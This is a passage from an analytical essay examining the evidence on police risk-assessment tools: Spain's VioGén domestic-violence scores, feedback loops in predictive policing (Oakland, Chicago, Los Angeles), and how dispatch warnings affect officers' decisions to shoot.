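More than 80 percent of the women described problems with the questionnaire. Some answered it in shock just after an attack, and one had an anxiety attack partway through and went to hospital. About a third had never learned their risk level. Asked about the system as a whole, 48 percent were negative, 32 percent mixed and 19 percent positive.

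Eticas calls the sample small and unrepresentative. It reached the women through a support network, which may attract people whom the authorities had served badly. Still, the 31 interviews are enough to establish that some officers fill in the form under conditions likely to produce wrong answers, though not how common this is.

Eticas interviewed no police officers, which is a larger problem for this question. Its conclusion that officers are "delegating their agency" to the system rests on the 2014 figure. Eticas also restates 95 percent of assessments as "95% of police officers", which is a different claim because a few officers could have made most of the changes.

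The audit's statistics are weaker evidence about risk scores than its wording suggests. Eticas examined the cases of 126 women whose partners killed them between 2009 and 2019 after an earlier police report. It counted 71 of them, or 56 percent, as "false negatives" because they had no protection order. But judges grant those orders, and the data did not include VioGén's scores. A judge may have refused an order to a woman with a high score or granted one to a woman with a low score. Without the scores, the data also cannot support the audit's claim that the system gave lower scores to women without children. The data show only that 6 of 21 childless women had an order, compared with 48 of 100 mothers, and with so few childless women that gap could be due to chance.

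Eticas also writes that the system gives out only as many "extreme" scores as resources allow. Resources did influence the designers' choice of cut-offs, but under the 2025 protocol the cut-offs stay fixed while the system is running, so a budget cut would not automatically lower anyone's score. The ministry could clear up much of this confusion by letting outsiders see the scores and what happened afterwards.

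### Fifty-five of 98 women

New York Times reporters reviewed reports that a Spanish judicial agency published almost every year from 2010 to 2022, and found the risk levels of 98 women who were later killed by partners or former partners. Police had recorded 55 of them, or 56 percent, as negligible or low risk. (This is unrelated to the 56 percent in the Eticas audit.) The ministry counted 247 women killed since 2007 after a VioGén assessment but would not release their risk levels. Sanz Gallardo combines the two counts as 55 of 247, or 22 percent, but the 55 were found among the 98 women whose levels the reporters had.

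The ministry objected that some of the killings took place more than a year after the first assessment, and that in others the killer was a different partner. Both are fair objections to treating all 55 as mistakes by the software. A more basic difficulty is that between 87 and 94 percent of active cases were rated negligible or low risk at the end of each year from 2015 to 2021, according to government bulletins compiled by Eticas. Even a tool that was good at identifying danger could therefore have given low scores to many of the people who were later killed.

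A hypothetical group of 100,000 women, with 90 percent at the two lowest levels and the ministry's overall homicide rate of 0.03 percent, shows what 56 percent implies.

| Level | Women | Killed | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible or low | 90,000 | 17 | 1 in 5,300 |
| Medium or above | 10,000 | 13 | 1 in 770 |

On these assumptions, women at the higher levels were about seven times as likely to be killed, even though most of the victims had low scores. The true ratio could be quite different, because the 98 women are not a random sample and the yearly bulletins include many cases that police had already moved down after a first assessment. Police protection may also have prevented some deaths at the higher levels. But the count of 55 is compatible with a tool that usefully ranks women by risk.

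Catanzaro reports an earlier count that looks worse for VioGén. It comes from a leaked document, published by the newspaper *El Mundo* in 2014, on 15 women whose partners had killed them that year after a previous report. Fourteen of them, or 93 percent, had been at the lowest risk levels. Nearly the same share of all active cases was at those levels a year later, which is what one would expect if the scores were unrelated to homicide. Fifteen deaths are too few to show whether they were, and the form has since changed.

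The developers' results for the 2019 homicide scale, as Eticas reports them, suggest how hard it would be for even a better tool to find these women. The scale picked out 84 percent of the cases that ended in homicide and correctly cleared 60 percent of the others. If 30 out of 100,000 women were going to be killed, it would flag 25 of them, along with about 40,000 women who would not be killed. Roughly one flagged woman in 1,600 would be killed. The developers reported that 19 percent of flagged cases were homicides, but that is possible only if about a tenth of the cases in their study ended in a killing.

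Police could not give 40,000 women constant protection. A commander in Seville told the Times that about 20 new cases arrive there every day and that protecting every victim would be impossible. A "low" label therefore often reflects a decision about where to send scarce officers. The 55 deaths do not show that the officers in those cases trusted the label too much. Showing that would require evidence in the files of greater danger that the officers had set aside.

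Some of the evidence in Lobna Hemid's case never reached the form. Her husband beat her with a piece of a wooden shoe rack in January 2022, and VioGén rated her at low risk. He killed her seven weeks later. Neighbours who had heard her screams and staff at her children's school who had seen signs of trouble told the Times that police had not interviewed them. A police report noted that she was tired and wanted to go home. Another woman, Luz, was repeatedly rated at low risk because she was too frightened and ashamed to tell local officers everything. After she worked with a specialist lawyer, her level rose to extreme and she received round-the-clock protection. In both cases, much of the problem arose at the interview stage, before police had a score to rely on.

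### The revision reported in December 2026

The ministry is now preparing another form. The interior minister announced on 1 December 2026 that it would include attempted strangulation, assaults during pregnancy, economic control, digital harassment, threats to children and cruelty to pets, according to RTVE's *Maslaska defiende que la violencia machista es una "realidad"* (2026). Some of these items refine existing questions, since the 2016 form covered pregnancy, controlling behaviour (economic and online) and attacks on animals, but it had no separate item for strangulation.

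Ministry sources told RTVE that the model was still in development. Two days later, Borraz (2026) reported in *El Gobierno ultima nuevos factores de riesgo para VioGén* that the new factors followed a study of dozens of murders and attempted murders, and that the next government would have to bring the protocol into force. A factor that is common among murder victims improves a forecast only if it is less common among the other women who report violence. Strangulation may well be less common among them, but researchers can't establish that from murder files alone.

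The same sources called the new form a "predictive model" that would allow a more individualised assessment. More indicators would place each woman in a narrower comparison group, but the result would still be a rate for women with similar answers.

Abolishing the "negligible" level has not moved most women up the scale. El Español's *Casi siete mujeres al día entran en el sistema VioGén en Málaga* (2026) reports that 4,504 of the province's 5,070 active cases, or 89 percent, were at low risk at the end of October 2026. Another 537 were at medium risk, 28 at high and one at extreme. With so many cases at low risk, finding that most of the women killed in Málaga had low scores would again, by itself, be little evidence for or against the tool.

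### When the score reaches a judge

VioGén produces a report for the judge and the prosecutor that lists every indicator along with the risk level, and flags cases it identifies as potentially lethal. The Basque police use a different tool, the EPV-R, whose result also goes to judges. A judge in either system is further from the evidence than the officer who conducted the interview, and may find it harder to tell whether a "low" rating came from someone speaking calmly or in fear.

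In 2016 Stefany González Escarraman went to the police near Seville after her husband had punched and choked her, and the VioGén algorithm rated her risk as negligible. She appeared in court the next day with a swollen black eye. The judge refused a restraining order, citing the score and her husband's clean record. Her husband killed her about a month later.

In 2018 a psychologist in Castellón, whom Catanzaro calls Itziar P., asked a court to stop her husband from seeing their two daughters. She had recorded him saying that they would all end up dead. The judge refused, partly because police had assessed the risk as low, and seven months later the father killed both girls. The police assessment forecast renewed violence against the mother, but the judge used it to decide whether the father could see his daughters. VioGén began to identify children at risk only in 2019.

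Both judges also had other reasons for refusing, and reporters found these cases because they ended in killings. The cases show that a low score can contribute to a refusal, but not that judges usually defer to the score. In Hemid's case, a court granted a restraining order within days despite the "low" label, and her husband largely ignored it.

Under the 2025 protocol, police send the court a new assessment after the first report only if the risk level has gone up. A judge could therefore continue to treat a man as "high" risk after police have lowered the case to "medium".

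### Blame, workload and labels

If officers do give VioGén's risk levels too much weight, it may be more because of their jobs than because they especially trust algorithms. Critics and officers mention several possible reasons, some better supported by evidence than others.

Fear of blame is a plausible but poorly documented explanation. Susana Pavlou, who co-wrote a European Union report on VioGén and similar police work, told the Times that the algorithm "kind of absolves the police of any responsibility" for assessing the situation. Agudo suspects nearly the reverse, that when the system fails, people will say a human failed to monitor it. Both are expert opinions, and neither is supported by a count of officers disciplined or excused.

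The override figures are also hard to explain by a simple fear of missing a dangerous man. An officer with that fear could protect himself by raising the level often, which the rule allows. If officers seldom do so, either the score already protects them enough from blame, as a low score seems to have done for some judges in Virginia, or raising the level has drawbacks for them. The score did little to protect the state in González Escarraman's case. Her family won a judgment in 2020 because the authorities had failed to assess the risk adequately and protect her.

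Officers can more easily see the work that raising a risk level creates. An officer who moves a woman from "low" to "medium" commits colleagues to patrols, a personal interview and a reassessment every month. Officers are almost certainly overstretched. A police union told the Times that in some places one officer is responsible for more than 100 victims, and active cases nationally rose from 55,000 in 2018 to 107,000 in September 2026, according to RTVE.

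It is much less certain that this makes them accept more scores. Eticas cites a 2020 work by Estévez Mendoza for the claim that officers relied more on the automatic result when the pandemic increased their workload. The audit first presents this as something "some suggest", but states it as fact in its conclusions. Sanz Gallardo also blames workload, along with anchoring on the first number an officer sees, but offers no new data. The ministry could test this properly with records it already holds, by comparing override rates in busy and quiet weeks at the same stations.

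The link between labels and measures is the best documented cause, because it is written into the rules. An officer who gives a "low" case the "low" measures is doing what the protocol requires, whatever he thinks of the forecast. The link can save lives. The president of the judiciary's observatory on domestic violence told Catanzaro about a man in Seville whose high score had led to an electronic wristband. Police saw the signal moving fast towards the victim's home and broke in as he was trying to suffocate her. But the link also means that when two women's totals fall just on either side of the cut-off, only one of them is entitled to patrols, though they face almost the same risk.

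DASH, the British questionnaire, suggests that this power does not depend on an algorithm. Catanzaro contrasts this paper checklist with VioGén's formula, but its gradings also came to work as predictions once police used them to decide which victims get coordinated help. Training British officers to be wary of computers would not help a woman graded "medium". In Spain, even an officer who understands that 14 percent of "low" cases lead to another report of harm must find a reason outside the form before he can raise the level.

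## When officers act on the forecast: models and field studies

A "high" VioGén level brings frequent patrols to a woman's home. If the patrols keep her former partner away, the records will show a "high" label followed by no attack, just as they would if the label had been a false alarm. When police instead respond to a forecast by looking harder for offences, they find some they would otherwise have missed, which can make a mistaken warning look correct. In both cases, acting on the forecast changes the evidence about the tool's accuracy, so an official deciding how much weight to give a score may be relying on a misleading record.

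### Harm prevented and offences found

Suppose a tool correctly gives each of 1,000 people a 30 percent chance of being attacked within a year if police do nothing. Police protect all of them, which prevents half of the 300 expected attacks. The records show 150 attacks and 850 apparent false alarms. Of those 850 people, 700 would have been safe anyway and 150 escaped an attack because police protected them, but nobody can tell which are which. A tool retrained on these records will put the risk for such people at 15 percent. If that is below the cut-off for protection, police will stop protecting them and the number of attacks will return to 300.

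Suppose a tool labels people "high risk" or "low risk" by tossing a coin. Each group has 1,000 people, of whom 200 commit an offence during the year. Police normally catch half of all offenders, so they arrest 100 people in the "low" group. They watch the "high" group more closely and catch three-quarters of its offenders, or 150. A validation study would find 50 percent more arrests in the "high" group and an AUC of about 0.56, even though the labels were random.

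### Risk under a stated decision

A forecast can avoid the first problem only if it specifies what officials will do in the meantime. The man in the earlier welfare-visit example had a 34 percent chance of assaulting his partner if nobody visited. If visits prevent one assault in five, his risk is about 27 percent if someone visits. Both figures are correct, but the records of men who received visits can confirm only the second.

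In their triage-score paper, Imai and colleagues build on this idea by sorting defendants into four groups, according to whether they would be arrested again without cash bail and whether they would be arrested again with it. The last two columns below give invented figures for each of two defendants' chances of belonging to each group.

| Group | New arrest without bail | New arrest with bail | First defendant | Second defendant |
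|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | No | No | 50% | 45% |
| Preventable | Yes | No | 30% | 5% |
| Backlash | No | Yes | 5% | 10% |
| Hopeless | Yes | Yes | 15% | 40% |

An ordinary risk score is the chance that a defendant is "preventable" (the predicted outcome happens only without bail) plus the chance that the defendant is "hopeless" (it happens with or without bail). Both defendants score 45 percent. Risk with bail is instead the chance of "backlash" (the outcome happens only with bail) plus the chance of "hopeless", so bail lowers the first defendant's risk to 20 percent and raises the second's to 50 percent.

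No court can both release a defendant and demand bail from him, so data cannot reveal all four percentages. They can reveal a difference, however:

risk without bail − risk with bail = preventable − backlash

For the first defendant, this is 45 − 20, or 25 points. Researchers can estimate the two risks by comparing similar defendants who received different decisions. Imai and colleagues restrict their scores to values that depend only on quantities of this kind. A court could still consider it a separate harm to require cash from someone who would have stayed out of trouble without that requirement.

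The comparison works only if the researchers know everything that influenced the judges. The Utah trial suits it unusually well because the judges worked from files, which the researchers obtained. They used a language model to convert the arresting officers' written accounts into data so they could compare cases with similar accounts. Among defendants whom the PSA recommended for release, in cases where judges did not see the recommendation, 9.8 percent of those released without bail were arrested again within two years, compared with 14.0 percent of those given cash bail. These raw figures would be misleading on their own because bail may have done harm, or the judges may have required it of riskier people.

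The paper develops a way of evaluating decisions and does not supply a triage score that a court could use.

### A feedback loop between two areas

A feedback loop can arise when police use a forecast to decide where to patrol and then add what they find to the data behind the next forecast. Ensign and colleagues model this in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017) with an urn of coloured balls. Each ball stands for a recorded crime, and its colour shows the area. Every day the department draws a ball, sends a patrol to the matching area and puts the ball back. If the patrol finds a crime, the department adds another ball of the same colour.

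Suppose Eastside and Westside have the same amount of crime, and a patrol in either has a 20 percent chance of finding an offence. Eastside starts with 55 recorded crimes and Westside with 45, perhaps because one officer wrote more reports. The table shows the average result if the department sends out 100 patrols each round, divided in proportion to the records.

| Round | Patrols (East / West) | Crimes found (East / West) | Total records (East / West) | Eastside's share |
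|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 55 / 45 | 55% |
| 1 | 55 / 45 | 11 / 9 | 66 / 54 | 55% |
| 2 | 55 / 45 | 11 / 9 | 77 / 63 | 55% |
| 3 | 55 / 45 | 11 / 9 | 88 / 72 | 55% |
| 10 | 55 / 45 | 11 / 9 | 165 / 135 | 55% |

The department never discovers that the two areas are equal. Over ten rounds, Eastside's lead in records over Westside grows from ten to 30, entirely because the department sends more patrols there, yet the larger gap makes the evidence against Eastside look stronger.

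Eastside's share moves up or down by chance, but the changes get smaller as records accumulate, so it does not keep rising to 100 percent. From a start of 55 and 45 records, it will usually settle between 45 and 65 percent. If the department had started with only 11 and 9 records, also a 55 percent share, the range would be about 34 to 76 percent. When a department starts with little data, a few early discoveries can determine where police patrol for years.

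In this model, a true runaway occurs only if crime rates differ between the areas. If patrols find an offence 11 percent of the time in one area and 10 percent in the other, the first area's share of patrols eventually approaches 100 percent, although a share proportional to crime would be about 52 percent. But starting from 50 records in each area, the first area's average share would take roughly 1.4 million patrols to reach two-thirds.

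The gap in records grows much faster if the department sends every patrol to the area with the most records. Eastside would get all 100 patrols in every round, even though crime is equal in the two areas. Westside would stay at 45 records because no officers would be there to find crime. Software that shows officers only a short list of top-ranked places works more like this than like the urn.

Ensign and colleagues' correction counts a discovery less when police were more likely to be in that area. In the two-area model, the department keeps each discovered crime with a probability equal to the other area's share of patrols. In the first round, it would keep on average 45 percent of Eastside's 11 discoveries and 55 percent of Westside's nine, or 4.95 from each. The gap between the areas stays at ten records while the totals grow, so Eastside's share falls to about 52.5 percent after ten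 rounds and 50.5 percent after 100. If the areas have different amounts of crime, the shares move towards the true ratio instead.

Reweighting requires the department to know how likely it was to send a patrol to each area. Every area must also get some patrols, because reweighting cannot account for crimes in a place that police never visit.

Crimes reported by residents weaken the loop but don't remove it. Suppose Eastside has 60 percent of the crime. In each round, residents report 30 crimes there and 20 in Westside, and each patrol has a 30 percent chance of finding an offence in Eastside and a 20 percent chance in Westside. With 100 patrols per round, Eastside's share settles at about 65 percent, which is above the true 60 percent but far below 100.

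### The Oakland simulation

Isaac (2018), in *Human in the Loop*, describes a simulation that he and the statistician Kristian Lum published in 2016, using drug-crime records from Oakland, California. They ran the records through the published formula behind PredPol, a commercial program that forecasts crime in small boxes on a map. For each box, the formula estimates the rate of crime at time t:

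rate = μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

Here μ is the box's background rate and each tᵢ is the time of an earlier recorded crime. A new record raises the rate by θω at once, and the effect fades at a speed set by ω. The formula has no term for how many officers were in the box, so a crime that a patrol happened to find raises the rate as much as any other recorded crime.

Oakland North's *Critics say a predictive policing system could amplify racial bias in Oakland* reports that Lum and Isaac found about 200 times more recorded drug arrests in some parts of the city than in others. Ensign and colleagues compared two Oakland areas with 609 and 7 recorded incidents, a ratio of 87 to 1. Estimates of actual drug incidents in the same areas were 3.69 and 2.36 a day, a ratio of about 1.6 to 1.

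The Markup (2021) reports that PredPol's formula would have sent police disproportionately to Black and Latino neighbourhoods. Lum and Isaac assumed that patrols would find additional crime in the areas the formula selected. When they added those crimes to the data, the formula favoured the same areas even more.

Lum answers several objections in *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, published by HRDAG, the human rights research group where she worked. One objection is that PredPol did not forecast drug crime. She and Isaac chose drug crime because health surveys measure drug use without depending on police. Another is that the estimates placed drug use at people's homes, although people also use drugs elsewhere. Lum replies that homes are a reasonable guide because about 65 percent of the recorded incidents concerned possession, and that the loop would arise even if the estimates were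 wrong.

She is right about the loop, though the estimates still matter for judging how inaccurate the first forecasts were. It is harder to say whether the loop would be as strong for the crimes that police usually forecast. Hardly anyone reports their own drug use to the police, so drug records depend heavily on where officers look. Isaac cites New York, where arrests for possessing marijuana in public rose from 1,851 in 1994 to 39,212 in 2003 after police changed their strategy.

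Burglary victims, by contrast, can call the police whether or not a patrol is nearby. Isaac cites Levitt's (1998) study of 26 large American cities, in which a 10 percent increase in officers per head was associated with a 1.54 percent increase in the rate at which people reported household thefts. In the urn model, 10 percent more patrols produce 10 percent more discoveries. If Levitt's figure is a fair guide, the feedback loop is much weaker for theft than for drugs.

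Reports from the public can still be skewed before any feedback loop begins. Another study that Isaac cites found that victims reported only 32 percent of property crimes, and that men and non-white victims were less likely to report. A neighbourhood whose residents distrust the police and report less crime could therefore get too few patrols.

Both models assume that officers go where crime is forecast, that they find more crime by being there, and that their presence doesn't prevent any. The last assumption is especially doubtful. If patrols deter burglars, police will record fewer burglaries in that box, and the next forecast for it will be lower. Whether the feedback loop strengthens or weakens depends on how many offences patrols find compared with how many they prevent.

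Scores for individuals can have the same problem, and HART's use of postcodes raised this concern. Oswald, Grace and colleagues acknowledged that if Durham police concentrated on high-scoring postcodes, they would arrest more of the people who lived there, and a later version of the model would then rate those postcodes as even riskier. HART did not direct patrols, so this loop would occur only if the force itself chose to concentrate on those postcodes, and nobody has shown that it did. But if police had patrolled some postcodes more heavily before 2013, the original training data would already have reflected those patrols.

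### Chicago's list of likely victims

In March 2013 the Chicago Police Department gave its district commanders a list of 426 people at high risk of gun violence. In *Predictions put into practice*, Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016) studied what happened over the following year.

The model behind the list estimated a person's chance of becoming a homicide victim using only two counts, both drawn from arrest records. The first was how many people arrested with that person were later killed. The second was how many later victims had not been arrested with the person but had been arrested with one of the person's fellow arrestees. Department staff then changed the list using the department's own intelligence, so the 426 people on it were not simply those with the highest scores.

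Commanders received almost no guidance on what to do with the list. The researchers held 43 interviews across all 22 districts and watched 48 presentations at management meetings, more than two-thirds of which never mentioned the list. Most districts simply told officers to make contact with the people on it. The advice senior staff did give included finding ways to detain these people for longer instead of arresting them for minor offences, even though they had been listed as likely victims.

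The department refused to choose people for the list at random, so Saunders and colleagues built a comparison group from 17,754 people who had at least one link to a homicide victim but were not on the list. They gave more weight to those who most resembled the listed people in age, record and risk score, which reduced the comparison group to the equivalent of 273 people. In the table, a ratio above 1 means the outcome was more common among people on the list.

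| Outcome in the following year | Ratio | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Victim of a shooting | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| Victim of a murder | 1.04 | 0.96 |
| Arrest for murder | 1.57 | 0.33 |
| Arrest for a shooting | 2.88 | 0.01 |
| Street contact recorded by police | 1.48 | 0.007 |
| Any arrest | 1.22 | 0.18 |

Being on the list had no detectable protective effect. People on it had more contact with police than the matched group and nearly three times the odds of being arrested for a shooting. The arrest result rests on only nine people from the list and five from the matched group, and its confidence interval runs from about 1.2 to 6.7. The researchers also tested several outcomes, which makes one striking result more likely to arise by chance.

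If the effect is real, extra street contact does not seem to explain it. Police instead said that they looked through the list for possible suspects after a shooting. Victims and offenders in gun violence overlap a good deal, so the list may have led detectives to some of the right people, and Saunders and colleagues think it may have helped solve cases. It could also have led detectives to the wrong people, and the study has no data on convictions. Police attention could also have provoked more shootings. The researchers found little sign of this, but could not rule it out because four of the nine arrests had no recorded date for the shooting.

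Officers were using a forecast of who might be killed to look for people who had fired a gun. This would be a mistake even if the forecast were perfectly calibrated, because it could still be weak evidence about who was responsible for a particular shooting.

Oakland North describes Robert McDaniel, a 22-year-old Chicagoan with no record of violence. He learned he was on the list when an officer came to his home unannounced and warned him not to commit further crimes.

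The danger to people on the list was real but easy to exaggerate. Only three of the 426, or 0.7 percent, were killed during the year, although that was 233 times the rate for an average resident and about twice the rate for the 17,754 people with similar links. The city had 405 homicides in that period, so preventing all three deaths would still have left 402.

The model's developers later reported that 29 percent of the top 400 people on a newer version of the list were involved in gun violence within 18 months. If "involved" includes arrests, and detectives were still consulting the list after shootings, they could have arrested some people partly because they were on it, and those arrests would have counted as correct predictions.

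### Arrests in the Los Angeles trial

Los Angeles police ran a randomised trial, which Chicago's police would not do. Between November 2011 and January 2013, officers in three divisions received a daily map for burglary, car theft and theft from cars. Each map marked 20 boxes, each 500 feet square, which officers were encouraged to patrol when they had time. An algorithm of the type PredPol uses picked the boxes on randomly chosen days, and a crime analyst picked them on the other days. Officers did not know which method had been used.

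Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, compared the arrests on the two kinds of day. Across whole divisions, the proportions of Black, Latino and white people among those arrested did not differ significantly. Total arrests did not rise either. Inside the boxes, arrests roughly doubled on the algorithm's days, but so did recorded crime, or more than doubled. (The counts for North Hollywood are adjusted because it had fewer algorithm days.)

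| Division | Arrests in analyst's boxes | Arrests in algorithm's boxes | Arrests per 100 crimes, analyst | Arrests per 100 crimes, algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 33 | 61 | 14.9 | 8.5 |
| North Hollywood | 34 | 57 | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Southwest | 102 | 208 | 10.3 | 10.7 |

The simplest explanation is that the algorithm was better at finding places with a lot of crime. Mohler et al. (2015), who reported the trial's main results, found that it predicted 1.4 to 2.2 times as much crime as the analysts did. With the usual amount of patrol time, crime fell by an average of 7.4 percent on days when officers used the algorithm's forecasts and 3.5 percent on days when they used the analysts' forecasts, though the difference could be due to chance. If the reduction is real, patrols were preventing some of the crime that would have confirmed the forecasts, an effect the Oakland simulation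 did not include.

The trial is good evidence that replacing an analyst with this algorithm did not cause a large change in who police arrested, though smaller changes could have gone undetected. In Southwest's boxes, Black people made up 70 percent of arrests on the analysts' days and 76 percent on the algorithm's. The margin of error on that difference was about 11 points either way. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge that arrests are an imperfect guide to stops and searches. Only about 1.6 percent of the Los Angeles police's contacts with the public end in an arrest. Brantingham and Mohler also had an interest in the outcome, since they had helped develop the software.

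The trial could not test for a feedback loop. The algorithm's maps and the analysts' maps were used in the same divisions and based on the same growing set of records, so a crime that police discovered while using one method's maps could influence later maps from both. Comparing the two methods would not reveal a bias that was building up in both. A better test would assign each division to one method for several years and compare police records with a survey of victims.

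The trial also could not show how the forecast affected officers' judgement. Brantingham and colleagues mention the worry that officers might view people inside a forecast box more suspiciously. But officers believed every day that their boxes were the riskiest places on their shift, so any extra suspicion would have affected both sides of the comparison equally. A department could test this by giving some officers the boxes with a warning about crime and others the same boxes as an ordinary patrol route.

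### What officers expect when they arrive

Officers often form expectations from a dispatcher's message before they meet anyone. The University of Colorado Denver's *Police shootings linked to inaccurate dispatch information* (2020) describes how Paul Taylor, a criminologist there, tested the effect of such messages in a simulator. Officers with laser guns heard a call about a possible trespasser and then responded to a video. In one version, the man quickly pulled a phone from his pocket.

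| Update from the dispatcher | Officers who shot the man with the phone |
|---|---|
| None | 28% |
| He "appeared to be talking on a cellphone" | 6% |
| He "appeared to be holding a gun" | 62% |

The 306 participants came from 18 agencies, according to Inlander's *Study*, a newspaper article about the experiment. Taylor assigned the messages at random, so the messages caused the differences. When he talked to officers afterwards, they often said they had based their decision on how the man moved his hand, and none of them mentioned the dispatcher.

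A later virtual-reality experiment found no significant effect of a dispatch message. It had only 77 volunteers, about half of them from law enforcement, divided among four combinations of message and object. With about 20 people in each group, it could have missed even a large effect.

Taylor's figures cannot show whether officers gave the message too much weight. A report of a gun is evidence, and how much weight it deserves depends on how often such reports are right. In *How Prior Information and Police Experience Impact Decisions to Shoot*, Johnson, Cesario and Pleskac controlled how often the report was right. Their 51 officers and 102 students saw photographs of men holding a gun or a harmless object and had 650 milliseconds to press "shoot" or "don't shoot". Some photographs followed a message that the man was armed. The message was right 75 percent of the time, and participants knew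 it was generally but not always right.

With the message, participants wrongly shot 20.2 percent of unarmed men, compared with 14.7 percent without it. They also failed to shoot 15.9 percent of armed men, down from 22.0 percent. This is roughly how a sensible person would respond to imperfect information, since a better-founded expectation of a gun leads to fewer failures to shoot armed men but more shootings of unarmed ones. Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much harm each error does, and shooting an unarmed man does terrible harm.

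Expectations can also come from sources other than messages. In *Modeling police officers’ deadly force decisions in an immersive shooting simulator*, 659 Milwaukee officers responded to video scenarios. The type of scenario and the suspect's behaviour influenced their decisions most, and also affected how ready they were to shoot at the start.

A forecast could become part of the dispatcher's message. Researchers working with police in Camden, New Jersey, have proposed using machine learning to estimate the danger to officers from emergency calls. They defined "high risk" broadly, to include injuries to officers, suspects who had weapons or resisted arrest, suspects who ran away, and crimes still in progress. They also told the algorithm to treat a missed danger as ten times worse than a false alarm. Their published results for calls involving weapons give these figures:

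| Forecast | Calls | High-risk calls | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 633 | 109 | 17% |
| Low | 339 | 53 | 16% |
| All | 972 | 162 | 17% |

The "low" label gave officers almost no information. The researchers call the "low" forecasts credible because only 16 percent were wrong, but labelling every incident low risk would have been wrong 17 percent of the time. A second method, which allowed a "can't tell" result, produced that result for half of a sample of 100 calls. The researchers present the work as a demonstration that needs better data, and don't claim it is ready for use.

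The model's seven predictors were Friday, Saturday, evening, the three summer months, and the number of recent emergency calls from the same police sector. A "high risk" message based on them would mean little more than that it was a summer weekend in a busy neighbourhood. An officer might easily hear it as a warning about the man at the door, although none of the predictors describe him. The number of earlier calls accounted for about 80 percent of the model's fit, so people in neighbourhoods with many emergency calls would meet warier officers most often.

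Like the warnings in Taylor's study, a risk score that arrives before an encounter can probably change how an officer interprets an ambiguous movement, perhaps without the officer noticing. Someone deciding within a second has no time to reconsider whether a percentage describes a group or an individual. The size of the effect may be very different, though, because "He appeared to be holding a gun" is a witness's claim about this man now, while "high risk" summarises what happened on other calls. Officers might discount the vaguer warning, or imagine something worse than a caller would have described.

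No study discussed here has tested how officers respond when a risk score replaces the dispatcher's message. Taylor's simulator would be well suited to this. Researchers could randomly assign officers to receive no forecast, a "high risk" label, or a percentage with the base rate beside it, and then show them all the same man taking out a phone. They would also need scenarios in which he takes out a gun, because a useful warning should prepare more officers for one.
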